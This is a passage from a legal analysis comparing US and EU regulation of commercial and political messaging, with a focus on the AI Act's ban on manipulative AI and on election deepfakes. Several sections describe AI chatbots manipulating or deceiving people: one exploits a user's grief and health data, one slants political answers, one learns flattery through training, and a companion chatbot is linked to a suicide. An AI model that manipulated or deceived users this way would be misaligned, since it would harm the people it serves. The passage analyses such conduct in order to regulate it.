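| Rule | Commercial messages | Political messages |
|---|---|---|
| National Do Not Call Registry, opened in 2003 | Telemarketers generally may not call registered numbers to sell goods or services. | The registry does not cover calls that only seek votes or political donations. |
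| CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 | Senders of marketing email must use honest subject lines, give a postal address and honour requests to stop. | The Act does not cover them, because it regulates email whose main purpose is to promote a commercial product or service. |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 | Marketers need prior written consent for calls with an artificial or recorded voice. | Campaigns need prior consent to make such calls to mobile phones. They may make up to three in 30 days to a home landline without it. |

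The Do Not Call and email rules leave out campaigns because they apply only to selling. The robocall statute regulates the technology, so it covers campaigns too. Political consultants challenged it in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), arguing that an exception Congress had added for calls collecting debts owed to the government favoured some messages over others. The Supreme Court agreed, but it removed the exception and left the ban in place, so the consultants still could not make political robocalls.

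In 2021 the Court adopted a narrow definition of an automatic dialling system, so many tools that send campaign texts to a list of numbers fall outside the ban. But the 2020 decision suggests that American courts may accept a rule that restricts a technique whatever the message. Recorded calls, for example, interrupt people in the same way whether they promote a product or a candidate.

### The Digital Services Act

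The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not generally distinguish between selling and campaigning. Under Article 25, online platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The decision need not involve a purchase, so the rule could apply to a platform that made it needlessly difficult to report a fake candidate or switch off a personalised feed.

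Article 25 is narrower than it sounds. It excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers, so consumer authorities handle tricks that lead to a purchase, and data protection authorities handle those that extract consent to the use of personal data. It also binds only online platforms, which store what users post and distribute it to the public, and exempts the smallest of them. It probably does not apply to a private conversation with a chatbot, because that is not normally distributed to anyone else. The Commission's proposal of November 2026 would extend similar wording to all traders.

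The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million, partly for breaching Article 25. X let anyone pay for a blue tick that users had learned to read as proof of identity, and the Commission found this design deceptive. The tick could mislead people about a seller or a politician, and the Commission did not have to show that it had cost anybody money or changed a vote.

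Article 26 requires platforms to let users see that something is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons it reached them. It also bans advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. Another article bans profile-based advertising to users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. Otherwise, platforms may build profiles from ordinary data, such as a user's interest in gardening, if they comply with the GDPR.

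Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. A regulator can therefore judge a company's precautions without tracing the effect of one message on one voter. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under these articles, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election.

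The risk extends beyond paid advertising. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, monitored five elections in 2024 and 2025 and found 735 TikTok accounts that posed as parties or candidates. After the group reported the accounts, TikTok removed 78.9% of them, which suggests that its own checks had missed many.

### The Political Advertising Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), known as the Political Advertising Regulation, applies to campaigning in particular. As the legal scholar Max van Drunen notes, it contains the first definition of political advertising in EU law. Put simply, a message can qualify in either of two ways:

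- It comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or someone acting for one, and is not purely private or commercial.
- It comes from anybody else but is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws or regulations.

In both cases the message must also normally be provided for payment, through in-house activities or as part of a political advertising campaign. The definition excludes opinions expressed in a personal capacity, and editorial content unless a third party pays for it. To decide whether a message is designed to influence a vote, authorities look at its content, sponsor, language, timing, audience and objective. They may not infer the design solely from the message's actual effect.

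The Regulation does not govern the content of advertisements. A campaign can falsely tell voters that its rival closed a hospital and still comply if it labels the advertisement properly, though national law may punish the lie.

Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and states whether it was targeted. An accompanying notice must give the amounts paid and where the money came from. If the advertisement is targeted, its audience must also be able to find out which kinds of personal data were used and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it. A publisher that cannot promptly correct missing or false information must take the advertisement down. In the last month before a vote, all but smaller publishers must deal with complaints within 48 hours. This deadline addresses one fault of Ohio's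 law on campaign lies, which could leave a complaint unresolved until after the election. The Ohio complaints concerned false claims, however, while these concern missing labels.

The rules on targeting apply only online, and they are strict. A campaign may use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement only under these conditions:

1. Whoever controls the data collected it directly from the person concerned.
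2. The person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting does not involve profiling with sensitive data.

Cambridge Analytica's project would have failed all three conditions. It took most of its data from people's friends, none of whom had agreed to political advertising, and it scored their political leanings. A guess at someone's politics counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong and based on harmless facts. The preamble to the EU Regulation also condemns pre-ticked boxes and repeated requests for consent, and anyone who refuses must have an equivalent way to use the service without political advertising.

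Campaigns may not target people whom they know with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below the voting age. Where the voting age is 18, they can still target 17-year-olds who consent. Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers, but may not use personal data to choose which of them receive one.

In the chatbot case, these EU rules on personal data protect the woman better as a voter than as a customer. Her poor sleep is health data. If the chatbot used it to tailor a paid political message to her, that would probably count as profiling with sensitive data, which is unlawful even with her explicit consent. A company could generally use the same data under the GDPR to sell her a sleep programme if she explicitly consented, as long as it did not advertise to her on an online platform. American law on falsehoods, by contrast, protects customers better than voters.

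Foreign sponsors of political advertising face a limit that doesn't exist in ordinary advertising. In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising firms may serve only sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote in that election or referendum, or companies established in the EU and free of foreign control. Countries may set a longer period. The rule relies on sponsors to make honest declarations, because firms have to challenge only those that are obviously wrong.

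Most of the Regulation has applied since 10 October 2025. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's or firm's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover, and data protection authorities can impose GDPR fines for unlawful targeting.

### Unpaid answers from a chatbot

If someone asks a chatbot whom to vote for and nobody has paid for the answer, whether that answer is political advertising depends largely on why the chatbot gave it. The EU Regulation's definition of political advertising does not mention chatbots, and the phrase "normally provided for remuneration" is unclear. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, told the Commission that in ordinary usage the phrase could cover a service that people usually pay for, even when nobody has paid. In the examples in the Commission's draft guidance, it seemed to mean that somebody had paid.

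The Regulation can also apply to "in-house activities", which include an organisation's own efforts to influence a vote. But according to its preamble, these activities matter only for the chapter on targeting, not for the rules on labels. The draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) likewise applied the targeting rules to parties that do their own targeting. The table gives the most likely results.

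| Why the chatbot praises the candidate | Political advertising? | Label required? | Limits on targeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign pays the operator. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The party runs the chatbot itself. | Yes, in-house | Probably not | Yes |
| The operator favours the candidate and instructs the chatbot accordingly. | Probably, in-house | Probably not | Probably |
| The model picked up a preference in training that nobody intended. | Probably not | No | No |

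The woman could read the same words in all four cases. The operator that promotes its own favourite is the most troubling, because it may know a great deal about millions of voters and would probably not have to tell them what it was doing. It would need their consent to tailor the message with personal data, but it could give everyone the same slanted answer without asking. An accidental bias might affect just as many votes, but nobody designed it to, and the Regulation does not allow authorities to infer a design from the effect alone.

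Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA could fill part of this gap if a chatbot belonged to a very large platform or search engine. Its operator would then have to assess the risk to elections, whether or not anyone had paid. Under the Regulation's preamble, very large platforms and search engines that publish political advertising should also include it in those assessments.

### Google and Meta leave the market

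Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the new rules applied. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, which also covered advertisements on social issues. Google objected to the broad definition of political advertising and the lack of reliable data on local elections, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. TikTok had refused political advertising since 2019.

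On the day the rules took effect, Bortoletto (2025) reported from Brussels that platforms and political actors were warning that the rules would dry up public debate. The platforms had an interest in blaming the law, since they could have avoided its hardest requirements by offering political advertisements without personal targeting. They would still have had to identify political messages in two dozen languages and collect details from every sponsor, for advertising that brought in a small part of their revenue. Small parties and new candidates probably lost the most, because they have fewer followers and get less press coverage. Campaigns also gained a reason to put more effort into unpaid posts, which generally need no label.

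The European Commission published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules applied. Ireland's regulations initially included a grace period until the end of October, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force*. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to notify the Commission of their penalties.

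The first formal evaluation was due in June 2026, two years after the last European Parliament election. It must cover the definition of political advertising and the effect of new technology, so chatbots would be an obvious topic to include. With Google and Meta no longer selling political ads in the EU, there is also much less paid online advertising to show whether the limits on targeting work.

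## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, 2021–2026

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to manipulative AI systems whether they promote a product or a candidate, and whether or not anyone paid for the message. The EU's other rules are narrower. Its Political Advertising Regulation covers only certain political messages, and its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) covers only what traders do. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. These two bans come closer than anything else in EU law to a single standard for manipulation in commerce and politics. But both require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and it is much easier to show that someone lost money than that a changed vote harmed anyone.

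### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its draft of Article 5(1)(a) banned only "subliminal techniques", which influence people without their noticing, when used to distort a person's behaviour. The ban covered only physical or psychological harm. It would not have applied to a chatbot that talked a man out of his savings in an ordinary written conversation, because he could see everything it wrote and his loss was purely financial.

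The Future of Privacy Forum attributes several of the later changes, including the new types of technique and the addition of financial harm, to amendments from the European Parliament.

| Part of the ban | 2021 proposal | Adopted text | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique, in (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Wider |
| Vulnerability, in (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Wider |
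| Link to behaviour | "In order to" distort it | With the objective or the effect of distorting it | Wider |
| Distortion, in (a) | No further definition | Must appreciably impair an informed decision and lead to a different one | Probably narrower |
| Type of harm | Physical or psychological | Any type, including financial | Wider |
| Degree of harm | Any | Significant | Narrower |
| Likelihood of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely | Slightly narrower |

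The switch from "in order to" to "objective or effect" matters especially for chatbots, because investigators can rarely show that a company planned what its model said. But the word "significant" excludes a great deal of manipulation that the rest of the wording would cover.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how it interprets the bans. The Commission approved their content on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them partly to help national authorities enforce the bans, and no court had yet offered a competing interpretation. They advise reading the bans narrowly, because breaches interfere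 most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines.

### Manipulative and deceptive techniques

The Act does not define any of the three types of technique in Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to see, words hidden beneath other sounds, and "misdirection", which means drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. A written conversation seldom fits these examples, since the user reads all of it. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, suggests that a chatbot might prime users with certain ideas, such as religious ones, and so change their attitudes without their realising. He accepts that this would be very hard to prove in court, and that researchers doubt whether subliminal techniques work at all.

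The Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. A person may be aware of the attempt to influence her and still be unable to resist it. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, to the point of causing significant harm. A chatbot that mentions a customer's dead father just before offering her a subscription largely fits this example, apart from the harm.

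The European Commission says the ban covers systems that manipulate people even if nobody intended them to, although the word "purposefully" in the ban suggests that intent is required. A model may pick up manipulation from its training data, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If flattery or pressure earns better ratings, the model may learn to use them. The Commission makes an exception if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

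Learned manipulation is difficult to distinguish from incidental manipulation, since both can result from training that nobody aimed at manipulation. In practice, the outcome of a case would probably depend on the provider's precautions. A court might also reject the Commission's reading, because it gives the word "purposefully" little effect.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. Again, no human has to intend the deception. The Commission says that hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate by accident, may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if nobody intends or uses the system for sensitive subjects such as health, education and elections. The chatbot's false claims about heart attacks and about the hospital vote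 both concern sensitive subjects, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would protect the company less than it would for a wrong film recommendation.

This approach is also wider than the Political Advertising Regulation, which does not let authorities infer from a message's effect alone that it was designed to influence a vote. A model that picked up an unintended political preference and deceived voters as a result could meet this part of the AI Act's test.

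Article 50 of the Act separately requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and to label deepfakes. Leaving a synthetic voice unlabelled can help make it a deceptive technique, but a label does not guarantee that the system is lawful, because the Commission accepts that some people will be deceived or manipulated despite it.

### Objective, effect and distortion

A provider or deployer may have the objective of distorting someone's behaviour, and the Commission considers that the system itself may have it too. This objective is different from the system's official purpose, since companies do not declare manipulative aims in their instructions for use. If nobody can establish an objective, the effect is enough for the ban to apply. The effect need not have happened yet, but there must be sufficient evidence that it is likely.

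One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot whose provider wants people to live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and urges them to exercise without rest or water, and it is reasonable to expect that some will follow the advice and have a heart attack. If the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies despite the provider's good intentions.

The Act takes its definition of material distortion almost word for word from the UCPD but drops "transactional" before "decision", so any decision can count, including a vote. The Commission adds that distortion can affect how people form opinions and beliefs.

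The European Commission calls the UCPD a "valid source of inspiration" and carries over much of the case law. Authorities need only show that a technique was likely to distort a decision, and they should normally consider an average member of the group the system targeted. Accurate information can mislead if the trader presents it badly. The Commission also cites *Compass Banca*, a 2024 ruling in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

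When manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may consider the particular person targeted. The FTC's 1983 letter on deception offers little help in such cases. Investigators could therefore ask what the chatbot did to the woman in the invented case with what it knew about her father and her sleep.

The Act requires an "appreciable" impairment, so proof of a slight influence would not be enough. The Commission takes "appreciable" to mean a "substantially reduced" ability to make an informed and autonomous decision, which sounds like a stricter standard than "appreciable" suggests.

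Article 5(1)(b) does not mention informed decisions because, the Commission explains, people in the protected groups already have a reduced capacity to make them. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban, since anyone can experience it and it does not indicate a person's social or economic position. The woman in the chatbot case would not qualify just because she lives alone and worries about the rent, though she might if she were unemployed or deeply in debt. A system that exploited her loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

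### A lost sum of money and a changed vote

The Act does not define "significant harm" either. The Commission understands it as a significant adverse impact on people's physical or psychological health or on their financial and economic interests. Authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, as well as the context and the cumulative effect of several actions. These criteria would probably give the following results for the chatbot case and some variations on it.

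| What happens | Significant harm? |
|---|---|
| The woman pays €15 a month for a programme that does nothing. | Probably not, unless she can no longer afford essentials |
| She spends her life savings on worthless treatments. | Yes |
| She believes the programme protects her heart and stops taking her medicine. | Yes, if serious illness is reasonably likely |
| She votes for a candidate she would otherwise have rejected. | Probably not |
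| She misses the election because the chatbot gave her the wrong date. | Probably not |
| Political messages from a chatbot lead some users to attack people. | Yes, if injuries are reasonably likely |

The subscription costs €180 a year, and she might get the money back. The Commission does not say how large a loss must be. Its examples are more serious, such as predatory loans aimed at desperate people, or expensive medical treatments and deceptive investments that cost older people much of their savings.

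The ban would probably not cover a company that takes €15 a month from each of a million customers. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". Under the FTC's unfairness test, many small losses can be enough.

A regulator would have a better case if it considered harm to users' health as well as the money they paid. The ban applies to systems reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if they do not harm every user. A chatbot that tells thousands of people with heart trouble that a sleep programme halves their risk may well lead a few of them to neglect their treatment. If the company could have foreseen this and did nothing, the false claim might bring the whole system under the ban, even though most customers lost only €15 a month.

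A deceived voter loses some control over a political choice without becoming poorer or less healthy, and the Commission's definition of harm does not include that loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the Act with the GDPR, which restricts some automated decisions that have a legal or similarly "significant effect" on a person. The Forum suggests that profiling people for political targeting could have such an effect without causing significant harm.

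Harm to others can count, since Article 5(1)(a) covers "another person or group of persons". The losing candidate, for instance, may miss out on a salary. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so an investigator would have to show that the chatbot had probably changed the result through thousands of private conversations and secret ballots. If the winner later helped to close a hospital, patients might suffer serious physical harm, but other politicians would have had to support the closure too. The Commission requires a plausible causal link and excludes harm from outside factors that the company could neither foresee nor control. Article 5(1)(b) mentions harm only to persons, but the Commission reads it as covering groups as well, because the Act's preamble refers to groups for both bans.

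It is less clear whether damage to democracy counts as harm in its own right. The Act lists democracy among the values it protects, and "group of persons" could mean an electorate. The Commission accepts that authorities should consider systemic and indirect effects. It says broader social harms may add to physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, but does not say they are enough on their own. Its political examples involve extremism or violence, and none involves manipulation that peacefully changes an election result. One is a chatbot that pushes discontented migrants towards extremist views, and another is a chatbot whose misinformation divides society and may lead to deaths.

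A court could reasonably decide either way on whether harm to democracy counts. The Act's stated aims support counting it, but the high fines and the Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly are reasons not to. Under the present guidelines, a regulator would take a considerable risk by bringing a case based only on changed votes.

### Lawful persuasion and ordinary advertising

The Commission separates manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which the ban does not cover. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should be open about its objectives and how it works, give relevant and accurate information, and help people judge that information for themselves. For example, the Commission contrasts a company that openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support with one that secretly detects consumers' emotions to offer them products at higher prices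 when they are most likely to buy.

The European Commission adds that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This distinction is a poor guide to elections, because a candidate may win votes honestly and then do nothing for those voters, and a manipulative campaign may get people to vote in their own interest.

Consent can also matter, since a language learner could agree to subliminal techniques if she understood what she was choosing. The Commission does not consider a chatbot that hides its sponsor to be engaged in lawful persuasion, because the user does not know its objective. But that alone does not make the chatbot illegal under Article 5, which leaves out manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. This leaves a wide gap between what the Commission recommends and what the Act forbids.

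Under Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, authorities should not regard "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with the law as harmful manipulation "in themselves". This gives advertisers limited protection. A seller whose chatbot conceals payment or invents a deadline has probably breached the UCPD, so it cannot claim to comply with the law. Even a lawful type of advertising can fall under the ban if a particular system uses it in a harmful and manipulative way. An authority investigating an AI advertisement will therefore probably look first at whether it complied with consumer and data protection law.

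The same recital describes the bans as complementing the UCPD. Unfair practices that cause consumers economic harm remain illegal with or without AI. If the €15 subscription causes too little harm for the AI Act to apply, a consumer authority can still act against the false health claim and the false deadline, because the UCPD does not require significant harm.

Recital 29 does not give political campaigns the same reassurance, which is odd because freedom of expression normally protects political speech more strongly than advertising. The Commission's guidelines partly fill the gap by stating that complying with the Political Advertising Regulation when using personal data will help campaigns keep their profiling and targeting within the limits of lawful persuasion. But a campaign could comply fully with that Regulation and still lie about the hospital. And if a case about votes fails because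 nobody can show significant harm, the EU has no general ban on misleading voters that could be used instead.

### What critics say the ban misses

In *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, Boine (2025) argues that the ban covers too little. She considers its focus on subliminal techniques outdated, objects to its emphasis on purposeful manipulation, and thinks the Act rests on mistaken assumptions about human rationality. She would interpret the Act's key terms more broadly and define manipulation differently.

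The Commission's guidelines answer part of this criticism well. The Act also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that people notice, and the Commission does not require that any human intended them. By citing *Compass Banca*, the Commission also acknowledges that ordinary people have biases. If the courts follow the guidelines, the references to subliminal and purposeful techniques will limit the ban much less than its wording suggests.

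The complaint about rationality is harder to answer. The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the available options, their risks and benefits, and even how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. Few people meet that standard when they choose a phone contract or vote for a member of parliament. If most ordinary decisions fall short of it, the standard is not much help in judging when a chatbot has impaired a decision.

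Krook is concerned with harm that builds up over long conversations, especially with chatbots that people use for therapy or companionship. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to his widow, the chatbot reinforced his despair about the climate. Each message may seem insignificant, and the company may have intended only to keep the user engaged. Krook thinks it would be difficult to prove that the chatbot manipulated the man purposefully, or that it caused his death when he was already in a poor mental state.

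He also doubts that labels would help. People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, as users of the Eliza program did in the 1960s. He cites a Meta-funded study that found people trusted an application more when it carried a notice that it used AI.

The Commission has a strong answer on the law itself. Its guidelines state that psychological harm can accumulate over time, and that its exact timing does not matter as long as it is reasonably likely. One example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Krook based part of his analysis on a draft preamble that Parliament published in 2023. He wrote that the intention of the chatbot's creators or users would have to be proven, though he took this to mean little more than foreseeable harm. The guidelines now say that intent by the provider or deployer is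 unnecessary.

His point about proof still holds. The Commission excludes harm caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee, such as depression brought on by events in a user's personal life. Many people turn to companion chatbots because something has already gone wrong, so a company could often blame the harm on that earlier trouble. The ban also covers harm that is only reasonably likely, so an authority could avoid part of the difficulty by examining how the system affects many users. It would need the company's conversation records or good experiments to do so.

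The same problem arises with gradual political influence. A chatbot might slant its answers slightly for months without sending a voter any single message she would remember or complain about. Even if investigators could show that the slant had changed her views, they would still have to decide whether a changed view is a significant harm.

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises the Commission's guidelines for addressing elections only indirectly and giving no concrete examples. It calls for effective enforcement and for later assessments based on actual incidents. The Commission could reply that it listed elections among the sensitive contexts for false information, explained how the Act relates to the Political Advertising Regulation, and promised to review the guidelines regularly. It could also say that each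 case needs its own assessment and that other laws address elections more directly.

That reply does not make the guidelines much more useful to someone investigating election manipulation. The guidelines describe fraudulent products, harmful toys and predatory loans in some detail, but give no example of a system that deceives voters. If the Commission had included an example in which a system changed someone's vote, it would have had to say whether it considers a changed vote a significant harm.

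### The Commission's review of May 2026

The Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs to change. The Commission published its first such review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on 20 May 2026. The Commission would consider adding a practice only if the existing bans did not cover it and other EU laws left a gap. It found a possible gap for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and saw no need for any other change yet.

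Most member states that took part in the discussions wanted to keep the list of banned practices unchanged, because they had little experience with it. Just over 10% of the 547 responses to the Commission's public consultation in the summer of 2025 proposed new bans. The Commission treated respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the consultation is weaker evidence of support than that figure suggests.

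Several respondents raised dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission thought that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) already covered the most harmful cases, and that the UCPD and the Digital Services Act (DSA) might cover others. It promised to keep monitoring them. This answer works better for shops than for campaigns, since neither the UCPD nor the DSA would normally cover a political party's chatbot that canvasses voters in private.

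In a footnote, the European Commission gave examples of suggestions that did not appear to meet the threshold for a ban, including AI-generated personas for political messaging and cloned voices in consumer applications. It did not explain its reasoning for either. A particular persona could still fall under the existing ban if it deceived people and caused significant harm.

The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. It found many political disinformation campaigns, mostly involving deepfake images and videos. It thought some of the systems behind them might meet all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a) or (b), and others might belong in the Act's high-risk category for AI that influences votes. AI-assisted scams might also fall under the bans, depending on how national authorities interpret significant financial harm.

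These incidents came mainly from press reports. A convincing fake video of a politician is likely to make the news, but a chatbot that quietly steers people towards a product or party may never be reported. The database is therefore better evidence that the bans miss certain visible abuses than that they cover hidden ones. The Commission considered only incidents reported up to the end of May 2025, to leave time for analysis, so its findings do not cover the year before the report appeared.

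### The 2026 amendments and the start of enforcement

The European Parliament and Council acted quickly on the gap for sexual images. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026. It added bans on AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, and left the two bans on manipulation and exploitation in place. Radel-Cormann (2026) reported in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that the new bans were due to apply from 2 December 2026.

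Including systems that generate sexual images of people in the existing ban on manipulation would not have worked. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) cover only harm that results from a distorted decision or other behaviour, and the Commission had concluded that these systems do not manipulate the person depicted into harmful behaviour, however badly they hurt that person.

Companies have had to obey the manipulation bans since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them began to apply only on 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, are responsible for most enforcement. They can open a case themselves or act on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. A journalist or a rival candidate could therefore report a chatbot even if none of the voters it deceived had noticed. If a case has effects in other countries, the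 authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts there, and the Commission can decide whether the system is illegal.

A political party would probably not count as a business when it campaigns, so the Act would limit its fine to €35 million. For the largest AI companies, the limit would be 7% of worldwide annual turnover, which could be billions of euros. A company that deceives consumers could also face separate proceedings under consumer law.

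The Future of Privacy Forum describes supervision of the bans as highly fragmented and decentralised. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but the Commission reported in May 2026 that they were still doing so, and noted a lack of practical experience with the bans. An authority choosing its first manipulation case would have good reason to start with a chatbot that led people to lose their savings or encouraged self-harm, since it could show significant harm without having to decide how much harm it does to manipulate someone's vote.

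## Election rules for AI-made voices, images and messages, 2023–2026

Most lawmakers who wanted to protect voters from AI targeted deepfakes rather than manipulation in general. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that falsely appear to show a real person or event. They are easier to define than manipulation, and an investigator does not have to show that one changed a vote. American judges have still blocked several of these laws on free speech grounds. The man behind the best-known political deepfake in the United States was acquitted of election-law charges but fined $6 million for faking a phone number.

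### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls from what sounded like President Joe Biden. The voice used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). It urged people to "save" their vote for November and, according to the League of Women Voters, falsely warned that anyone who voted in the primary would lose the right to vote in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a prominent local Democrat.

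Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. One of his clients was Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but Kramer admitted acting without Phillips's knowledge, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Kramer needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150, according to Starks (2024) in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, responded within weeks. In February 2024 it confirmed that existing robocall law covers cloned voices (Fortune, 2024). The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC concluded that an AI-generated voice is artificial. A call with a cloned voice therefore requires the same consent as a call with a recorded one.

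The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits callers from displaying a false number in order to defraud or harm people (*In the Matter of Steve Kramer*, 2024). One commissioner dissented. The cloned voice mattered mainly as evidence of Kramer's intent. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2024), Gomez explained that he had apparently meant to defraud voters by misleading them about their voting rights. If he had displayed his own number, the same recording would not have broken this Act. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought (WBUR, 2024).

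In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Those offences seem to describe exactly what he did, and he had admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025) reports that his lawyers had argued the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. Biden was also not on the ballot and won through write-in votes, which gave the defence grounds to question whether he was a candidate. Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether one of these arguments persuaded them or they doubted that Kramer meant to keep people from voting.

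The League and three voters also sued Kramer and three companies in federal court. They relied on the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, as well as on telephone law and New Hampshire election law. In a consent judgment published by the League of Women Voters (2025), two calling companies acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters". The League reported that Kramer never appeared in court and that the judge entered a default judgment against him. The plaintiffs won, but the judgments are weak precedents because nobody argued in court that a polite, false message about voting rights is deception rather than intimidation.

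Telephone law worked better because it required proof of simpler facts. The FCC could establish who placed the calls and whose number they displayed, and it did not have to decide whether an unsanctioned primary was an election or whether Biden was a candidate in it. It also did not have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. But the two telephone statutes apply only to phone calls. They would not have covered Kramer's recording if he had posted it on social media, and they do not cover the invented case, in which the woman opens the chatbot app herself.

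### Why the Federal Election Commission made no special rule

Federal election law already bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to clarify that this ban covers deliberately deceptive deepfakes.

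In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule and instead issued a short interpretation that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Its chairman, Sean Cooksey, had argued that Congress had given the agency no power to regulate AI more broadly, and that the agency should first study how campaigns were using the technology.

There is a good case for that decision, because a forged letter can do the same damage as a cloned voice, and a rule written around the software of 2024 would soon have been out of date. But the old ban is very narrow. Kramer was acting alone, so the FEC might not have been able to treat him as any candidate's agent. The ban also does not clearly apply when a campaign puts its own name on an advertisement that contains a fake clip of its rival, because the campaign is not pretending to speak for the rival.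 A separate provision covers anyone who poses as a candidate's representative, but only when they do so to raise money.

In May 2024, the FCC proposed that political advertisements on radio and television disclose AI-generated content. Federal law still did not regulate such advertisements in 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. In September 2026, Shapanka, a lawyer at another firm, wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns and AI developers had to work with outdated rules written for other problems.

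### How the state laws are built

The states moved much faster. Texas and California passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019, and New Hampshire added two in the summer after the robocall. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists five more states that enacted bills in the first half of 2026. By August, 29 states had such laws in effect, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts had permanently blocked the laws in two others, California and Hawaii.

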